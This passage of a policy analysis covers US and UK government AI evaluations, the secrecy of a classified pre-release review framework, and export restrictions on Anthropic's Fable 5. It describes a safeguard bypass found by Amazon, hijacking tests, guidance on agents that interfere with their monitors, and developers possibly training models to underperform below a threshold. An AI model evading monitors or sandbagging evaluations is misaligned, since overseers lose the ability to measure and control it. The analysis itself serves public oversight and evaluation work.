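| Hacking: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software: PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
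| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined scale | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The bottom row comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

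p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI took the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones, and found the abilities and difficulties that fitted them best. It gave each of the five subjects equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject.

On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and a lead of 200 points roughly triples them. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the scale predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

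Such a scale is good for ranking many models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks and for estimating roughly how far apart they are. CAISI sensibly chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, held token budgets and agent software constant, and reproduced DeepSeek's self-reported GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

But the scale reduces each model's ability to a single number, and the table shows that ability varies by subject. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, including all three in mathematics, and far lower on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. The 199-point gap between them is an average of these uneven results and depends on weighting the tests equally. A buyer who wanted a mathematics tutor would see almost no lag. One of the weakest scores, the 32% for hacking, is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only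 some of the tasks and used a statistical model to fill in the rest.

Converting points into months adds more uncertainty because the result depends on when American companies released their models. CAISI gave no margin of error for the eight-month lag. Its chart covers only publicly released models, so it can't show how far ahead unreleased American models are. A lag in months also doesn't measure how much harm a model could do.

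Other estimates differ from CAISI's. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, showed it holding fairly steady. In July, Britain's AISI put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. AISI's estimate covers only hacking tasks, so both institutes could be right.

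The difference could matter for policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. By that reasoning, a four-month lead would allow half as much slowing as an eight-month lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that such figures settle much. She argues that Americans have kept worrying about Chinese progress even though evaluations consistently put Chinese models behind. She says nobody she asked in Washington could name a lead that would be large enough.

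The V4 Pro report also reversed an earlier finding on cost. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35% less. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. In 2026 V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, its nearest American equivalent, on five of seven tests. CAISI included no security or censorship findings this time.

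### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two reports followed in July 2026, after the June order to stop publishing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In hacking, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older, a gap within the British range. CAISI had dropped the abstract puzzles from its test suite, so the six-month overall gap is not strictly comparable with the eight-month gap for V4 Pro.

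In CAISI's security tests, none of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model also seemed to resist custom attacks better than other open-weight models, though less well than American closed ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help build working exploits when the task wasn't presented as malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did. CAISI noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

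Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed a week later and covered only hacking.

On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained full control of a target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In AISI's 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company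 network by itself if given a way in.

This was quick and useful threat assessment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) compared the joint result with Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models. But the assessment was thin evidence about K3 as a whole, because its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rested on ExploitBench alone and its text did not name the American models. It was also slightly inconsistent with CAISI's own report, which had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench.

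### Technical findings and official statements

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the 2025 results much more strongly than the testers did. In NIST's announcement, he said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

The security results give the second claim some support, at least for DeepSeek. The first claim holds much better for hacking than for knowledge or mathematics. In the scores CAISI published that December, V3.1 was 1.2 points behind the best American model on MMLU-Pro and beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. Lutnick also generalised from three models by one company to all foreign AI, which would include British and French models.

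Readers didn't always distinguish the report's wording from Lutnick's. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) said the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", a phrase Lutnick used in the announcement.

The 2026 reports are more restrained. NIST published the V4 Pro results without quoting a cabinet secretary, and CAISI's first key finding was that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The GLM-5.2 report uses "probably" and "appears potentially" where the evidence is weak.

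### Grading a competitor

One objection to these reports is that CAISI has a stake in the result. The Decoder wrote that it "likely has its own political agenda". The suspicion is reasonable because NIST's current list of the institute's duties includes helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

CAISI can reply that it publishes its methods and others can check them. The Chinese models' weights and most of the benchmarks are public, and the reports give the agent software, token budgets and settings. A laboratory with enough computing power could rerun much of the work, and DeepSeek or Z.ai would have good reason to publicise a serious mistake.

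This reply is good but incomplete, because much of the gap comes from tests that outsiders can't freely repeat. V4 Pro's two largest deficits against Opus 4.6 were on the unpublished puzzles (17 points) and PortBench (16 points). CAISI has a good reason to keep PortBench private, since models would soon be trained on published questions, but outsiders have to take those scores on trust. An independent body could rerun PortBench under a confidentiality agreement and check the scores without releasing the test.

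The safeguard comparison in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report partly reflects how people use the models. CAISI tested American models with the outer filters their customers get, and Chinese models without added filters, as someone would run them at home. This is a fair comparison of what users receive, but not of the underlying models, and a company that added its own filters to GLM-5.2 could get different results.

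The strongest evidence against simple bias is that CAISI has published findings that favor Chinese models. It reported that V4 Pro was cheap and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. It also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it.

Political pressure can still affect which subjects CAISI covers. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the CCP, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship, although the Action Plan called for them. The reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 contain no such findings. His letter also shows that both parties are demanding more criticism of Chinese models from CAISI.

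In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) pointed to a different limit of testing, warning that Chinese models' security properties can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, a good score on CAISI's tests is weak evidence that a model contains no backdoor.

### Private reports on American models

CAISI handles American models very differently, through agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024, so the total rose to five developers. According to NIST, the agreements cover testing before and after release and allow work in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards.

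Officials from other parts of government can join the tests. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some on advanced models that the companies had not yet released. Few of the results are public. NIST's incomplete list of CAISI news from November 2026 has notices about five evaluations of Chinese models, while its only reports devoted to American models cover the two joint tests of late 2024.

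Voluntary access explains much of the difference, since a developer that lends CAISI an unreleased model could refuse next time. CAISI needs no such cooperation to test a model that anyone can already download. It may therefore have to keep quiet about American models to retain the access that makes it useful to its own government.

The American results are poor reassurance because the public knows how many evaluations CAISI has done but not which models failed, how badly, or whether the developers fixed them. NIST says that the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", but outsiders have almost no way to check this.

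It also weakens the reports on Chinese models, even where the measurements are sound. Someone who reads only CAISI's publications will see the flaws of Chinese models in detail and may conclude that American models are secure, when CAISI has shown only that they did better on the same tests. AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Readers also can't tell whether CAISI would publish a result that embarrassed an American company as readily as it published the 94% for R1-0528. AISI has given some evidence that it would, by naming Anthropic and OpenAI in its report on the August incident.

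Most of what the public learns from CAISI about American models comes from its comparisons of Chinese models with them. The GLM-5.2 report gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8, all with their outer safeguards switched off. A developer has little reason to object to scores that show its model ahead. But these scores also show that CAISI can publish results for named American models, even in hacking, without revealing a working attack, so the need to protect hazardous details doesn't explain why it publishes so few.

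## The halt to American public reports in June 2026

CAISI had published little about American models before June 2026. That month President Trump put other agencies in charge of measuring how well American models can hack, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The rules for the new tests were still secret in November.

### What the executive order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Much of it concerns ordinary cyber defence, such as protecting federal networks and prosecuting people who use AI to hack. Its third section, on testing, gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers.

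The benchmarking process measures only a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order, although CAISI has tested models for both abilities.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. One aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

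The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Some news reports wrongly described a preview of up to 30 days before public release. The order sets a maximum length for the government's review but no minimum, and it sets no length for the partners' access. A full 30 days would be enough for UK AISI's standard tests, but a developer could offer much less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions an earlier draft that reportedly allowed 90 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a short review among the order's possible gaps, along with narrow criteria and major developers declining to take part.

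Three bodies lead the work: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps defend civilian networks). The NSA's director decides the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

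The order classifies the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) treats the threshold as classified too, which makes sense because that process sets the threshold. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework, and policymakers expected to see its details. The order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the review can't formally block a release. That summer, the administration used other powers to restrict particular models.

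This was a change for an administration that had promised to leave developers alone. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) attributes the change partly to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos and partly to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

### The instruction to CAISI

The first sign of tighter control came before the order. The Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft on 5 May. By the afternoon of 11 May the announcement was gone from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions, and Reuters could not determine why.

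On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal cited people familiar with the matter as saying that White House officials had instructed CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed the executive order. The article also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The same unnamed sources said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials believed Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI and other companies had reportedly defended CAISI to officials.

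The White House's only on-the-record response to the Journal came from its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, who said that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She neither confirmed nor denied that he had given CAISI an instruction. The account of the halt therefore rests on one newspaper's anonymous sources.

In July, before the order's deadline for the framework, CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, one of Kimi K3. Officials may have lifted the halt early, exempted Chinese models or approved each report separately. An exemption for Chinese models would explain why CAISI has published nothing devoted to an American model since June. CAISI's earlier practice would also explain this, because its last such report dates from 2024, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements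 with OpenAI and Anthropic had not provided for public transparency either. The halt mainly put reports on Chinese models at risk, since CAISI had no regular series on American ones.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, defended those reports in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open findings benefit later researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He also praised the NSA's expertise and acknowledged that adversaries might steal American technology. He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible".

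That request is cautious because it lets the administration decide how much is possible. Four days later, the Office of Senator Ted Budd issued a press release with a firmer title, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither text is independent evidence of the halt, because Budd cited the Journal's article for it.

### The framework that nobody may read

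On 3 August an unnamed official speaking for the White House told Axios that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". Asked about publication, the official said that the lack of a classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

Accounts of the next day's meeting with companies come from unnamed sources. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), officials told the firms that the framework would stay private and that they would hold a public event to promote it later that month. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still had not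 released the framework.

By then the administration faced a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four agencies on 1 September. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that the nonprofit wanted a court to order the release of the unclassified records by the end of the month.

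The government's first response was to release 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything, and that the pages showed little except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were part of the discussion.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The government still declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's letter of 30 October came with an index of what it was withholding. The table follows the account of the index in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small news site that read the letter and the index.

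| Withheld record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

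The framework's date in the index supports the White House's claim that it met the deadline. The messages also show that officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so.

The national security ground is harder to reconcile with the White House official's August remark to Axios. That exemption applies to classified records, but the remark implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified the document later. The government also claims that it can't separate any part of the 60 pages for release. That is surprising for the framework, because the order calls for it to cover ordinary matters such as confidentiality and intellectual property. A judge can read withheld records in private and decide whether the claim is justified, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling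 by 6 November.

### Why keep the tests secret?

The administration has argued its case in little detail. The October letter warns of "grave damage to national security" but does not publicly explain how that damage would occur. Outside commentators, including critics of the order, have given fuller reasons.

One argument for classifying the tests is that publishing them would reveal what the government knows. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes much of the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A foreign intelligence service that saw the full list of test attacks would also learn which attacks it left out.

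Test results can also be sensitive. Semafor's commentary *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the real use of early access is to give the government "a head start on what's coming". Officials who learn in May what hackers will be able to do in June can repair their own systems first, or use the same methods against someone else. Publishing the results would shorten that head start. This threat-assessment argument for withholding results is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company has used yet.

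Developers could also inflate their scores by training their models on the tests, which is why CAISI keeps PortBench private. A capability threshold gives developers that want to avoid government attention a reason to lower their scores instead. They could train a model to fail a few known tasks so that it stays just below the threshold.

This worry is weaker under the 2026 order than it would be under a licensing law, because a developer that dislikes the review can decline it, which is much easier than rigging a test. Hickok points out that participating companies will presumably learn how their own models score. The companies best placed to game the threshold will therefore know more about it than university researchers, who have no model to sell.

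### Why publish?

Outsiders can catch mistakes in published test results. Under the order, as interpreted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, and nobody else with the right expertise can spot an error. Government testers do make errors. Readers could notice the mismatched o1 scores of 2024 only because both versions were public. That error did no obvious harm, but a similar one in a classified test could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

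Smaller developers need to know the rules. Industry sources told Semafor that firms the White House had not briefed might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. That would be a problem for a voluntary scheme, which can review only the models that developers submit.

Buyers of AI systems, by contrast, need to know whether a failure comes from their own set-up or from the model. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that public evaluation findings would help them tell. CAISI's reports on Chinese models already provide some of this help.

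Officials could brief members of Congress in secret, but Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for them and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Members could therefore struggle to check whether the NSA treats similar models alike.

Several protests concerned possible favouritism. Allen (2026), speaking for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies and should not choose in secret who gets access to advanced models. Homeland Security News Wire says that secrecy invites suspicion whatever the outcome of a review, because people can attribute an approval to cronyism and a refusal to politics. None of this is evidence that officials have favoured anyone under the framework, but honest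 officials would have no way to prove that they had not.

The critics did not all want the same policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. He seems to have minded that the rules were voluntary as much as that they were secret, so he may have wanted firmer ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, clearly wanted lighter rules, and told Semafor that the White House was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Neither man could tell from the published order how firm the rules were.

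### Different information, different arguments

The disagreement is much smaller when each kind of information is considered separately. Few people want the government to publish a working attack, and it is hard to see how a hacker could use the terms of a confidentiality agreement. The table gives the best argument on each side for each of the main kinds of information.

| Information | Reason to withhold | Reason to publish |
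|---|---|---|
| Working attack | Anyone could use it | Almost none: only those who must fix the flaw need it |
| Test item | Developers could train on it, and adversaries could see what the government looks for | Outsiders could check that it measures what testers claim |
| Method | Techniques for getting past safeguards also work for criminals | Outsiders could find errors and repeat the test |
| Score | It could direct attackers to the most useful model or to an unfixed weakness | Buyers could compare models |
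| Headline result | It could cost the government its head start | The public and Congress could learn what models can do |
| Threshold | Developers could aim just below it | Smaller firms could tell whether the review concerns them |
| Rules of the review | Little, unless they describe the tests | Firms could decide whether to join, and Congress could check for fair treatment |

The case for secrecy from the public is strongest for test items, but someone still needs to check them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would keep the final decision. But an extra check would be hard to fit in if the government has a model for only 30 days. The centres also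 work under contract to the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

Public reports can safely include the number of attempts a model gets, the software around it and the way testers count a success. A score means little without this information, and CAISI publishes such details for Chinese models. It would be reasonable to leave out the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard.

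For scores and headline results, the timing of publication matters more than permanent secrecy. If testers find that a simple trick gets past a new model's safeguards, criminals can learn from even a bare statement of that fact that the model is worth attacking. The reason for withholding the result weakens once the developer has fixed the flaw. If AISI's quick report on Mythos and the American scores in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report were acceptable, fear of helping attackers can't justify a general halt. The administration would need a further reason, such as protecting classified tests or keeping developers willing to cooperate.

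Homeland Security News Wire counts the definition of a covered model as safe to publish, but publishing the threshold may not be safe if it depends on particular secret tests. Officials could instead describe the threshold in words, for instance as the ability to break into a defended company network unaided, and keep the tasks and the passing score secret. A small developer could then make a fair guess about whether its own model is covered.

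Naming the trusted partners would tell thieves which companies hold a powerful unreleased model, and the government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists. But publishing the criteria for choosing partners carries neither risk. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write and publish those criteria so that a hospital group or regional bank could see whether it qualifies.

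The case for secrecy is weakest for the framework, at least if it contains what the order requires, because the order already made the 30-day limit and the list of agencies public. If the seven pages also describe the classified threshold, the usual remedy would be to black out those passages.

### What CAISI still publishes

On 16 October, CAISI's successor CAISSI issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA, summarised in the National Law Review, for handling incidents while developers train or test AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. If an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, the agencies don't attribute the incident to the agent departing from its task on its own.

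Developers are advised to restrict network access to an approved list, prevent agents from interfering with the systems that monitor them, and expect agents to find mistakes in the set-up. After an incident, they should keep the logs, shut down the run and pause similar agents. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the problem, perhaps by replaying what the agent did. AISI's hacking tests in July 2026 would not have met the advice on network access, because the agents could use the open internet.

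The document shows that the NSA's involvement does not by itself prevent publication. But the practices cover methods and contain no score or finding for a named model, so they are far easier to release than a test result. Under the practices, developers should also voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA once they have met their legal reporting duties. The practices set a lower standard for telling the public, which developers should do "when and where required".

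## Release restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, while officials were still writing the voluntary framework, the Trump administration restricted the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It ordered Anthropic to get export licences for foreign users and asked OpenAI to limit its launch to approved customers. CAISI tested both companies' models, but there is little sign that its results settled either case.

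### Anthropic's models, 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous hacking requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

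Fortune (2026) reported that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned a way past Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon's researchers had found, during a call with White House officials about something else. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

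Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter summarising Politico's reporting, describes three calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but would not commit to withdrawing the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned him he was making a bad decision.

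Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Senior officials had made the decision and President Trump signed off soon afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

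Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington the following week, including the well-known security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves* reported that, besides a technical repair, some officials wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it could have handled the release and its communication with the White House better.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the order until 30 June, when he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day.

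The withdrawal came with conditions. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce kept the right to bring the licences back if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

### The case against Fable 5

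News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) noted that Lutnick cited laws in his letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The public case for the order therefore comes mainly from officials' remarks to the press. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. On the calls with Amodei, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings as "proof".

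Anthropic disputed almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the model found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

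Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had tried the technique on known flaws and on code where they had planted flaws. She considered it ordinary defensive work. Dozens of other practitioners doubted that Fable 5 had shown any unique hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

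This is strong evidence that Amazon's examples were minor, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced, because careful researchers normally demonstrate a bypass on known flaws. The NSA may have tried something harder, but the government has not published its review.

Officials may also have had a more serious concern. Fortune relayed a Semafor report that they suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass that Amazon found. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) instead described a suspicion that such a group had gained access to Mythos 5 itself. Either would help explain the government's haste. But Anthropic's published repair addressed only the Fable 5 bypass, which called for better classifiers. Unauthorised access to Mythos 5 would call for better account security.

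That repair was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. The company claims the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Anthropic used the episode to propose a common scale for judging jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The last column of the table applies the scale's four criteria to Amazon's finding, using the public evidence.

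| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes users well beyond existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is right |
| Breadth | It works for many different offensive tasks | Apparently low, though the NSA's review is secret |
| Ease of weaponisation | One or two simple prompts are enough | Unclear: Anthropic describes a simple request, Moussouris a process with several stages |
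| Discoverability | Anyone can easily obtain the technique | Probably high, since defenders commonly ask for this kind of help |

A scale like this would have given both sides something more definite to argue about on 12 June. But as widely available models get better at hacking, each new jailbreak adds less to what users can already do with existing tools. It therefore scores lower on the first criterion, even if the harm it makes possible is the same or greater.

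### Using export law on a model

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

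The law firm considers both the restriction's target and its legal theory new. Commerce had previously treated a model's weights or source code as something it might control, but not the model itself. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Fable 5's users only sent it requests over the internet and never received its weights. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

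Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner in the world. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, Commerce might have argued that certain answers from the models were controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and identified no such answers.

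Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew its controls 18 days after imposing them, which made a court less likely to rule on whether the order was lawful.

The process was quick because few people had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, the Commerce office that runs export controls), told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but in his view such letters do not need their formal agreement (S&P Global, 2026).

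### GPT-5.6, 24 June to 9 July

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, since before Anthropic's models went offline. On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick. The same day, according to The Information, Altman told staff that the government had asked for a limited release.

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

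Officials requested the restrictions on GPT-5.6 because of what it could do, not because of a reported jailbreak, whereas they had restricted Fable 5 because its safeguards seemed to have failed. Most of the public evidence about GPT-5.6's hacking ability came from OpenAI. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Sol, the strongest of the three versions, as the company's most capable model yet for cybersecurity. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" level on its own risk scale.

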